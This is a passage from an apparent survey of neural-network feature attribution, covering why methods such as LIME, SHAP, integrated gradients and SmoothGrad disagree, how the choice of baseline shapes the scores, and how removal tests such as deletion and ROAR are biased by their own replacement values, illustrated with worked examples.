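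The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a photograph, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit matters. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less on tables and text than on image regions, which supports this explanation. But the study never tested the same pair of methods on both regions and pixels, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, so part of the gap must come from comparing different pairs.

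### How people choose between conflicting scores

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and judged whether the two explanations in each pair agreed. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of the pairs. The researchers had picked explanations that disagreed strongly, so this figure does not show how common disagreement is. The participants' answers when asked which of the two explanations they would rely on are more useful.

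People chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disputed pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third said that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Intuition is a poor guide here, because someone who expects a classifier to recognise wolves by their faces would reject the one explanation that correctly highlighted the snow.

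The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses gave an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. It is based on just 14 participants, those who said they met disagreements in their daily work. Seven described a personal rule, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, five had no solution, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. Nearly half of all the study's participants had also taken part in the earlier interviews about disagreement, so they were not a fresh sample. The result is good evidence that these practitioners had no standard procedure, but it cannot support a precise percentage.

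### Text models, small and large

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already found low agreement on text. They compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (based on IG) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT). They used two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge how the sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. They tested a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

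Their measure was Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Without ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These averages leave out pairs of methods where one is built on the other, such as IG and Grad-SHAP.

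Neely and colleagues give a reason to expect some of this disagreement. In a film review, a few strongly positive or negative words carry most of the signal, and there may be no fact about which of the remaining words matters more. Similarly, if two words in a pair of sentences make a contradiction only together, there may be no fact about which is more important. Several rankings could then be equally faithful to the model. Agreement was lower on the sentence pairs than on the reviews, as this would predict. But the order of unimportant words cannot be the whole explanation, because Krishna and colleagues found severe disagreement among the top words alone.

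A longer follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), repeated the comparison and reported similar results with two other correlation measures. Which pairs of methods agree also seems to change with the task. On DistilBERT, DeepLIFT correlated only weakly (tau between 0.13 and 0.25) with attention, a score computed from the weights a transformer uses to mix information between words. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that for models that summarise news articles, DeepLIFT and attention agreed more than any other pair, with a rank correlation of 0.64, while LIME tended to agree less with the other methods.

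The same pattern appears in related scores for larger language models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that trace a language model's output to training examples instead of parts of the input. Methods agreed closely only within the same family, apparently because each family defines similarity between examples differently. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined the importance scores that models give for their own decisions. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the features with high scores were often not the ones whose change would flip the decision, although Claude-4.6 did better.

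### Different methods, different quantities

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement does not mean that some methods work badly. They sort the methods into four groups by what they measure:

- *Prediction-sensitive* methods (gradient, SmoothGrad) measure how strongly the output responds to small changes.
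- *Fixed-reference* methods (gradient times input, most forms of LRP) estimate each feature's effect relative to a built-in reference, usually zero.
- *Reference-based* methods (IG, DeepLIFT) measure the effect relative to a baseline that the user picks.
- *Shapley-based* methods (Deep-SHAP, Grad-SHAP) average over many baselines drawn from the data.

They illustrate this with data from a known formula, plus random noise:

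$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$$

The features are independent. $X_1$ has an average of 0 and $X_2$ an average of 2, $X_3$ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and $X_4$ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. Koenen and Wright trained a network on 2,000 such cases and plotted the scores. The differences are easier to see by applying the methods to the formula itself for a single case, $x = (1, 2, 0.8, 1)$, where the output is 4.64:

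| Method | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = 0.8$ | $x_4 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 1.28 | 1 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| IG, baseline of averages | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values over the data | 1 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.6 |

The top feature is $x_3$ for the gradient, $x_2$ for IG from zero, and $x_1$ for IG from the averages. All three calculations are correct. $x_2$ contributes 2 to the output relative to zero but nothing relative to the averages, because its value equals its average of 2. The sign of the score for $x_3$ also flips in the last row, because the square of $x_3$ is 0.64, which is more than the square of its average (0.25) but less than the average of its square (1). The methods disagree even though the model is simple, with each feature acting separately.

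### Simulations with known effects

If the methods differ mainly in their reference point, their scores should still be correlated across cases. Koenen and Wright tested this on simulated data with 12 features whose true effects were known and were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained networks on the data and, for each feature, correlated a method's scores with the true effects over 1,000 test cases. They repeated each setting 200 times.

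The Shapley-based methods, and IG and DeepLIFT with feature averages as the baseline, tracked the true effects closely throughout. Gradient times input and LRP did nearly as well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones. Data preparation also mattered. Standard scaling subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, which makes zero the average, so methods with a built-in zero baseline make the same comparison as those with a baseline of averages. With that scaling and the usual ways of coding categories, most methods agreed with one another and with the true effects.

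Gradient and SmoothGrad did not track the effects at all, and for categorical features they often correlated negatively with them. This was inevitable for a linear effect, because the gradient is the same in every case. The test does not show that the gradient gives the wrong rate of change.

In another simulation, Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, only ten of which affected the output, and checked how many of those ten appeared in each method's top ten. For linear effects and categorical features, the plain gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly, even with little training data. IG and DeepLIFT with a baseline of averages were noticeably worse. They give a score near zero to a relevant feature that is at its average, as they did to $x_2$ in the table, even though its gradient is large. After the gradient and SmoothGrad, the most reliable method was one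 variant of Deep-SHAP, which beat the gradient and SmoothGrad on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of data. The gradient's success requires features on comparable scales. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its gradient a thousand times smaller, which could push income out of the top ten.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. This is well supported for the kind of agreement they measured, which is correlation across cases for each feature. Correlation ignores any constant shift, so it treats scores measured from zero and scores measured from the average as equivalent. The $x_2$ scores in IG's two rows of the table would correlate perfectly across cases, yet for this case $x_2$ ranks first in one row and last in the other. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed cared about the ranking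 within a single prediction. When Koenen and Wright reproduced the COMPAS comparison, they found high correlation feature by feature but low agreement between rankings.

Their simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, both of which occur in real data and larger models, and used only networks made of dense layers. They acknowledge these limits.

### Interactions and dependent features

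*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) studies the complications that those simulations left out. In its framework, computing a score means choosing how to fill in missing features and how much of an interaction to credit to each feature involved. A missing feature can take a baseline value, a value drawn from the data regardless of the other features (the marginal distribution), or a value drawn to fit the features that are present (the conditional distribution). A feature's credit can be *pure* (the change in output when it alone is switched on), *full* (the change when it is switched on after all the others, which is what occlusion measures), or *partial* (the Shapley average).

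Their example is the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_1$ averages zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is 1. Take a case with all four features equal to 1 and fill in missing features from the marginal distribution. The pure score of $x_1$ is 0, because without $x_2$ its effect is as likely to be negative as positive. Its full score is 3 and its Shapley value is 1.5. For $x_4$, which does not interact with anything, the pure score is 2 with the marginal distribution and about 2.76 with the conditional one. The extra 0.76 arises because a high $x_4$ is a sign that $x_3$ is probably 1, so $x_4$ gets credit for an effect that belongs to $x_3$ in the model.

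Herbinger and colleagues prove that these two decisions account for the disagreement separately. If two scores fill in missing features in the same way, their difference for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S)$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the interaction among the features in the set $S$, and the weight $w_S$ depends on how the two scores divide credit. In the example, the only interaction that includes $x_1$ is $3x_1x_2 = 3$. The full score credits all of it to $x_1$ and the Shapley value half, so they differ by 1.5. In a model without interactions the sum is zero. If two scores divide credit in the same way but one fills in missing features from the marginal distribution and the other from the conditional one, the gap comes entirely from dependence between features and disappears when they are independent.

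The GRANITE method reduces disagreement by splitting the data into regions. Among cases where $x_2 = 1$, the interaction $3x_1x_2$ becomes $3x_1$, and the pure, partial and full scores are all the same. On hourly records of bicycle rentals with ten features, GRANITE split working days from other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off. For a tree-based model, three rounds of splitting left 4% of the original gap between pure and full scores, and 11% of the gap between marginal and conditional scores. Splitting works less well when effects change smoothly, because it may then need many regions.

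The agreement has a drawback that the percentages do not measure. Scores inside a region compare each case only with others in the same region. In the region where $x_2 = 1$, the feature $x_2$ never varies, so its score is zero even though the model relies on it heavily. The definition of the region reflects its influence, but someone who reads only the scores will miss it.

The proofs also cover only the methods in this framework, which excludes the gradient and IG. In example B, IG's scores are $(1, 0)$, while the framework's pure, partial and full scores are $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$. Interaction and dependence are proven sources of disagreement, but the path along which a method collects gradients can be another.

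### Do different questions explain the disagreement?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from results like these that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of a feature's absence. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model". The survey recommends checking first that both methods score the same output and the same units, then comparing baselines and treatments of missing features, then estimating the error in each calculation. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. By this standard, the comparison of IG and SmoothGrad on pixels does not qualify, because SmoothGrad has no baseline.

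The checks are sensible, but the conclusion goes too far. Neely and colleagues ran the same methods with the same settings on two models and got an average tau of 0.43 on one and 0.11 on the other. The difference must come from the models or from how each method handled them. The formula from GRANITE shows one way this happens. Two choices that give different scores for a model with strong interactions give identical scores for a model without any. The size of the disagreement therefore partly reflects the model, and a large gap between pure and full scores is a good reason to look for interactions.

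Methods that target the same quantity can also disagree, which the diagnosis does not explain. IG and DeepLIFT both divide up the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, and Koenen and Wright put them in the same group. Ancona and colleagues found that the two usually agreed closely. On the film-review sentences, however, Neely and colleagues measured a tau between them of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and only 0.05 for DistilBERT, with the same baseline for both methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the known link between IG and DeepLIFT depends on the network's architecture and does not automatically extend to transformers. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but their average tau over the two models was 0.28. If both approximated those values well, they would rank words in nearly the same order, so at least one must be approximating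 them badly, and choosing the question more carefully will not fix that.

Biases in the methods may add to the disagreement. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on an older and a newer text classifier, with inputs including artificial sequences of only full stops and commas. It reports that a method can systematically favour particular words or positions, and that these biases depend on the method, the type of model and even the random seed used in training. If a method favours the start of a sentence whatever the model does, the resulting disagreement comes from the method's bias rather than from a useful difference in what it measures.

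In many other cases, the methods measure different quantities, and each measures its own correctly. The disagreement is then a problem only when the person's purpose doesn't determine which quantity they need. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a model uses a suspicious feature at all can look at gradients over many cases, and an analyst who needs to explain why this month's forecast is higher than usual can use a baseline of averages.

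A refused loan applicant who asks why has not said which baseline to use, and a field such as debt can count for little against one credit baseline and a lot against another. Someone has to decide which comparison the applicant is entitled to, and the model contains no information about that. The lender also has an interest in the outcome. Koenen and Wright warn that a choice of baseline can skew a display in favour of chosen features, and someone who tries several baselines and reports one has done this even without intending to. Saying that the methods answer different questions therefore moves the problem from choosing a method to choosing a question. That is an improvement only if people state the question openly, preferably before they see the scores.

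Few of the participants in Krishna and colleagues' study reasoned this way. One said that the choice between two methods depended on whether the user wanted a comparison with some baseline person or the model's immediate local behaviour. This matches Koenen and Wright's diagnosis. Most of the others chose by familiarity, publication date or fit with expectations.

Metrics that measure how faithful an explanation is to the model may not settle which method to use, because they can disagree too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found such disagreement when it compared these metrics on tabular data. Many of them delete the features with the highest scores and record how far the output falls. A deleted feature needs a replacement value, so the metric also has a baseline, and it will tend to give better scores to methods that happen to use the same one.

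## What does the choice of baseline assume, and can a test choose it?

Removal tests, integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP all require someone to decide what a missing feature looks like. Sundararajan and colleagues justified using a baseline by comparing attribution to blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the situation without the cause.

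### The 2017 advice and what it leaves open

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the network's output is near zero. By completeness, the attribution scores then divide up the output itself, so a reader can more or less ignore the baseline. They also wanted the baseline to contain no signal, which a near-zero output does not guarantee. For example, someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's output for "elephant" is zero. Attribution scores measured from that image would partly reflect the microscope.

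An image of random noise contains no objects either, but they noted that the black image they recommended for photographs may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they suggested replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros, an embedding that no real word has. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

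Example A shows how much depends on this choice. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, where the output is 1.5. IG gives these scores from four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature starts at the point where its effect stops growing, so its attribution is zero. With the baseline $(0, 1)$, the second feature's attribution is zero because its value is the same at both ends of the path. The ranking of the two features reverses even though both rows use the same model and input.

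The last row is a problem for the near-zero rule. Both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$ give an output of exactly zero, yet they rank the features in opposite orders, and a value of −2 is ordinary for standardised features. We would have to choose between them using the requirement of no signal, which has no precise meaning. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) traces the ambiguity to the lack of a quantitative measure of "missingness".

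### Zero is a value like any other

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined the common choices in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). One example is a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar of zero, and a researcher explains the model's high risk estimate with a baseline of zeros. IG multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero, so blood sugar gets no credit for the estimate even though the reading would be fatal. A healthy patient also gets an odd score, because the path starts at a lethal reading and rises to a normal one, so normal blood sugar gets a large score for lowering the risk.

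With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to black pixels, such as those in a photograph of a killer whale. Gradient times input has the same problem. Any other constant-colour baseline gives no credit to pixels of its own colour. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted this because they thought a missing feature should get no credit, but the whale's black pixels are not missing.

This could mislead a doctor looking at a dark skin lesion. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the lesion has a brightness of 0.05 and the skin around it 0.8. If the average gradient were the same for both, a black baseline would give each skin pixel a score 16 times that of a lesion pixel, while a white baseline would give each lesion pixel a score almost five times as large as a skin pixel's. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*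 (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020) rejected the black baseline for this reason, since black is strongly associated with melanoma, and used random noise instead.

*Deep Transfer Learning for Automated Diagnosis of Skin Lesions from Photographs* (2020) used a black baseline. It reported that the models focus mainly on the edges of lesions, and noted that this fits medical expectation because melanomas often have uneven edges. The models may well use the edges, but a black baseline would give a lesion's dark interior little credit even if the models relied on it heavily, so the maps are weak evidence that the edges matter more.

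Zero can also change its meaning without anyone noticing. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested attribution methods by shifting the inputs. Take a network $f_1$ and add the same constant $m$ to every input before the network sees it. A second network $f_2$ can undo the shift by changing the biases of its first layer:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

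The two networks then give the same output and the same gradients for every photograph. Their IG scores from a baseline of zeros can still differ, because zero represents a different image in each. If $f_1$ codes black as 0 and white as 1, and $f_2$ codes black as −1 and white as 0, the zero baseline is black for $f_1$ and white for $f_2$. For a linear model, the score of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$ with the coding of $f_1$ and $w_i(x_i + m_i)$ with that of $f_2$. Gradient times input changes in the same way, because it implicitly uses a zero baseline.

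*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kindermans and colleagues concluded that the zero baseline is unreliable and that the choice must suit the task. For IG, the fix is to define the baseline as a picture rather than a number. If the baseline is black under both codings, the shift cancels out of $x_i - x'_i$ and the scores agree. For methods with a built-in zero, how the data is prepared determines the baseline.

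### What the other baselines assume

The usual alternatives replace zero with another idea of absence, and each has its own blind spot:

| Baseline | What it treats as absence | What tends to get little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the image | Loss of fine detail | Smooth areas, which blurring barely changes |
| Uniform noise | Every value equally likely, regardless of neighbouring pixels | Mid-range values |
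| Gaussian noise around the input | A value somewhat above or below the present one | Everything, in a linear model |
| Average of each feature | The typical value | Features at their average |
| Training examples | Another case from the data | Features near their average, if the model is close to linear |

A blurred baseline matches people's intuition about lost information, but it can give too little credit to smooth regions. In the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, smooth white snow looks almost the same after blurring, so $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero there and the snow gets little credit. A white baseline would give the snow no credit, while a black one would give it the largest possible multiplier.

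Sturmfels and colleagues also considered a "maximum distance" baseline, which gives every pixel the allowed value farthest from its current one, so no pixel matches the baseline. But a viewer could still make out much of the original photograph, as in a negative, so this baseline does not represent missing information.

A single image of uniform noise has blind spots wherever a noise pixel happens to match the photograph. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes them. Gaussian noise centred on the input is above the input as often as below it, so a linear model's averaged scores are all zero unless the limits of the pixel range cut off some of the noise. For a network, the averaged scores reflect how the output curves near the input, so they describe something quite different from IG with a black baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show that this calculation closely resembles the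 version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input. They suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel out of a group.

Using the average of each feature as the baseline makes sense for many tables of data, but the average may not describe any possible case. The average of a yes-or-no field is a fraction, and the average of many photographs is a grey blur.

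### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues avoid a single baseline in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). Their method, expected gradients, averages IG over many baselines drawn from the training data. If $D$ is the distribution of baselines, the score is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

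The researcher draws a training example $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the line from it to the input, calculates the product in the brackets, and averages over a few hundred draws. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the training data. With the same number of gradient calculations, the estimate is less accurate than ordinary IG's because it averages over both the line and the data.

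With expected gradients, no pixel value gets zero credit by definition. Erion and colleagues showed on ImageNet photographs that the method highlights black objects that integrated gradients with a black baseline does not. A milder blind spot remains, because in a linear model a feature at its average value gets zero credit.

The make-up of the data also affects the ranking. In example A, suppose a share $p$ of the training examples are at $(1, 0)$ and the rest at $(0, 1)$. Averaging the scores in the table gives $(1 - p,\ 0.5p)$, so the first feature ranks higher if $p$ is below two-thirds and the second if it is above. A hospital could therefore get a different ranking for the same model and patient after adding a new clinic's records to the reference data. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether using a distribution only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose $D$. They regard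 the training data as a natural choice because supervised learning already assumes that the model will meet cases from the same distribution.

None of these baselines avoids unfamiliar inputs. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, point out that black images and random noise are both statistical outliers for most image classifiers. They suspect that a fixed baseline which suits every input and stays close to the data "may not exist". Training examples are real photographs, but the points on the path between two photographs are blends of both. These unfamiliar inputs affect IG's scores a good deal. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output along the path from a black image, it rose steeply while the picture was still very dark and then flattened, so most of the credit came from the network's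 behaviour on nearly black images.

### Choosing a baseline by testing it

The easiest way to choose a baseline, picking the one whose map best highlights the object, can favor an inaccurate map. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits they had altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. Their network classified over 99% of the altered digits correctly. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced maps that traced the digits clearly, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network depended heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was accurate even though it looked worse.

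A removal test can compare baselines without relying on anyone's taste. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that a network classified correctly, ranked the pixels of each with several baselines, and replaced the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. A faster fall in the output for the correct class counted as a better ranking. Baselines drawn from training examples or uniform noise beat most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. In a second version, the researchers replaced a box around the centre of each map's bright area. All the baselines then scored about the same and barely better than a map of random noise, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

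The results don't support a firm ranking of baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues tried only one strength of blur and one level of Gaussian noise, and they gave every baseline the same number of gradient calculations even though some need more. One objection to removal tests is that a photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. IG also runs the network on strange pictures, so anyone who accepts this objection has a reason to distrust IG too.

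Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) as a remedy. The researcher blanks out the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, a drop is better evidence that those pixels carried information than it would be without retraining. The test requires several rounds of training, and a correct attribution can still fail it. For the model that uses only income, when rent rises and falls with income, an accurate method gives all the credit to income. ROAR deletes income, the new model learns to use rent, and accuracy stays the same, so the accurate method gets a poor score. ROAR measures what information the data contain, which can differ from what the original model used.

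Haug, Zürn and colleagues (*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, 2021) ran removal tests on five tabular datasets, including credit card fraud, spam and COMPAS. They combined four methods (IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP) with six baselines, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise, and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell, on a measure that accounts for unequal class sizes. No baseline was best in every case. Training-data averages, Gaussian noise, a constant and a blurred copy all did fairly well, while uniform noise and maximum distance often failed to beat a random baseline.

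Uniform noise therefore did well on photographs and badly on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that random values fall outside the range of realistic records, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their blurred baseline shows that it can be hard to transfer a baseline from one kind of data to another. Blurring relies on neighbouring values, but the columns of a table have no natural order, so they blurred each record under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. The outcome was nearly the same as using a constant. They also used a small network with one hidden layer, so their ranking may not hold for larger models.

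### The test has a baseline too

Running a removal test requires choosing replacement values, which is the same decision the test was supposed to settle. In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is also the feature's IG score from the baseline $r$. For such a model, IG with the test's replacement values as its baseline therefore always gives the best possible order of removal.

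Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, where the output is 5. IG from $(0, 0)$ gives $(3, 2)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. IG from $(0.9, 0)$ gives $(0.3, 2)$ and ranks $x_2$ first. A deletion score adds up the outputs after each removal, and lower is better:

| Order of removal | Replace with (0, 0) | Replace with (0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4.7 + 2.7 = 7.4 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 |

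Each version of the test gives the better score to the baseline that matches it, so someone who believes that zero represents absence will run the first version and find evidence for zero.

For deep networks there is no such proof, but there are signs of the same effect in experiments. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred baseline did best when the test removed pixels by blurring. Goh and colleagues ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with IG and replaced the top regions with uniform noise. On one network, IG scored 21.5 with a noise baseline and 23.6 with a black baseline (lower is better), and the gap on a second network was similar. The noise baseline may really be better, since it does not hide dark pixels, but we can't tell from this test because it also used noise to remove the pixels. But Haug and colleagues used random noise in their tests and the uniform baseline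 did not win, so matching the baseline to the test helps but does not guarantee the best score.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem on a larger scale, applying more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored the methods by deletion, changing only how the test replaced pixels. The replacements included random noise, single values such as zero or the average, shuffled or averaged patches, and versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, for both a convolutional network and a transformer.

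Picard and colleagues also analysed linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, the best methods are those that rank by $w_i x_i$, including gradient times input, occlusion and IG from zero. If the test adds random noise to a feature, the expected change in output doesn't depend on the feature's value, so the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then the best methods. This needs correcting, because their noise lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so ranking features in the reverse order gives the lowest, and therefore best, deletion score. Their main point still holds, since the best method depends on which of two reasonable versions of the test is used, even for a linear model.

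A related test, insertion, starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and puts the top-ranked pixels back. For the convolutional network, its ranking of methods changed much less between replacements. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to it. A high insertion score may mostly reflect how few steps a method needs to make the image resemble the training data. Blücher and colleagues had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues found that this ranking also varied once they included replacements that removed more information.

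### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues then proposed two criteria for a good replacement. It should remove the information in a region, which they measured by how far the network's class scores shrank. It should also keep the image close to the training data, which they measured by the distance between the image's activations and those of the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did both, and those that removed more information produced images further from the training data. When they ran networks on images made entirely of replacement values, the networks confidently predicted a class for most of them, so networks often respond to an image that looks blank to a person as if it showed something.

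Using an image generator to fill deleted regions realistically fails on the wolf and husky classifier. If the snow is the most important region, the test deletes it and the generator paints new snow, because snow fits the rest of the picture. If the test deletes the animal, the generator may paint snow there too and add to the evidence. The generator works properly only if the classifier does not depend on the background, but the test is supposed to help determine whether it does. Picard and colleagues therefore require a replacement that does not depend on the image.

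Their proposed baseline depends on the model instead. They search for an image that makes the activations in the network's next-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer's output depends almost entirely on its constant terms. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of its spatial frequencies at the training-data average and adjust only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images differ greatly between models, and they gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying near the data than existing replacements.

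This is a sensible idea, but the improvement comes partly from how the replacement is chosen. The class scores are computed from the activations in the next-to-last layer, so an image chosen to make these zero will also do well on a measure based on the size of the class scores. Picard and colleagues note that zero activations also limit the distance to the nearest training image. A better trade-off does not show that the new replacement ranks attribution methods correctly, since nobody knows the correct ranking for these networks. The new replacement also assumes that an image contains no information for a network when the activations in one particular layer are zero.

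Knowing exactly how the system works does not remove the need for a choice either. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that weather researchers use as a simple example of chaos. Since they knew the equations, they could calculate the true derivatives and use them in place of the network's gradients in the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and IG. This gave three correct reference answers, and the one for IG still needed a baseline. Apart from one variant of LRP, the size of each attribution method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built on the same kind of formula, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Higgs and colleagues conclude that each reference is a ground truth only for the kind of method it matches.

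### A baseline on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the baseline. For a two-class classifier, they argue that a neutral input is one for which the network gives both classes equal probability, so the baseline must lie on the decision boundary. It should also lie within the region the data cover and be the point on the boundary closest to the input being explained. The last condition prevents the path between baseline and input from crossing the boundary several times, which they say corrupts the scores.

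The algorithm starts at the input and moves toward a randomly chosen training example of the opposite class. The farther the predicted probability is from one half, the longer the step. If a step overshoots, the next one heads toward an example of the input's original class, and the steps shrink until the probability reaches one half. The researcher repeats this to collect points on the boundary and picks the one nearest the input.

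Morasso and colleagues tested the procedure only on artificial data: two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images. The algorithm placed the boundary where two existing boundary-drawing tools did, except in one case where one of those tools failed. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, all the IG scores were positive, while more distant baselines gave mixed signs. They take this as an indication of reliability.

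The positive signs follow from the geometry. At the nearest boundary point, the line to the input runs in the direction of the gradient. Each difference $x_i - x'_i$ then has the same sign as the gradient it multiplies, at least near the boundary, so positive scores would appear whether or not they described the model well. The linear case shows the drawback. If the boundary is where $f(x) = w \cdot x + b = 0$, the scores are

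$$\mathrm{IG}_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

When the baseline is the closest boundary point, the input's values affect only the total credit in a linear model, not each feature's share. In the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the first feature gets 90% of the credit for every input, even one that the model puts in the positive class entirely because of $x_2$. The shares also depend on the units. Measuring $x_1$ in units a tenth of the size lowers its weight to 0.3 and its share to about 8%, because this changes which boundary point is closest.

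The nearest point on the decision boundary is still a good baseline for finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Explaining how an applicant differs from a typical approved applicant requires a different one.

### Stating the question

Higgs and colleagues argue that an explicit baseline can be an advantage, because it makes clear which question the scores answer, although many researchers treat the dependence on a baseline as a defect. They describe an experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict a year's average global temperature from a map of that year's temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 using three baselines.

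- With a baseline of zeros, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C. They were spread over the tropics and subtropics, where the planet receives the most sunlight.
- With the average map for 1850 to 1880, the scores explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. They highlighted land and the oceans of the middle latitudes.
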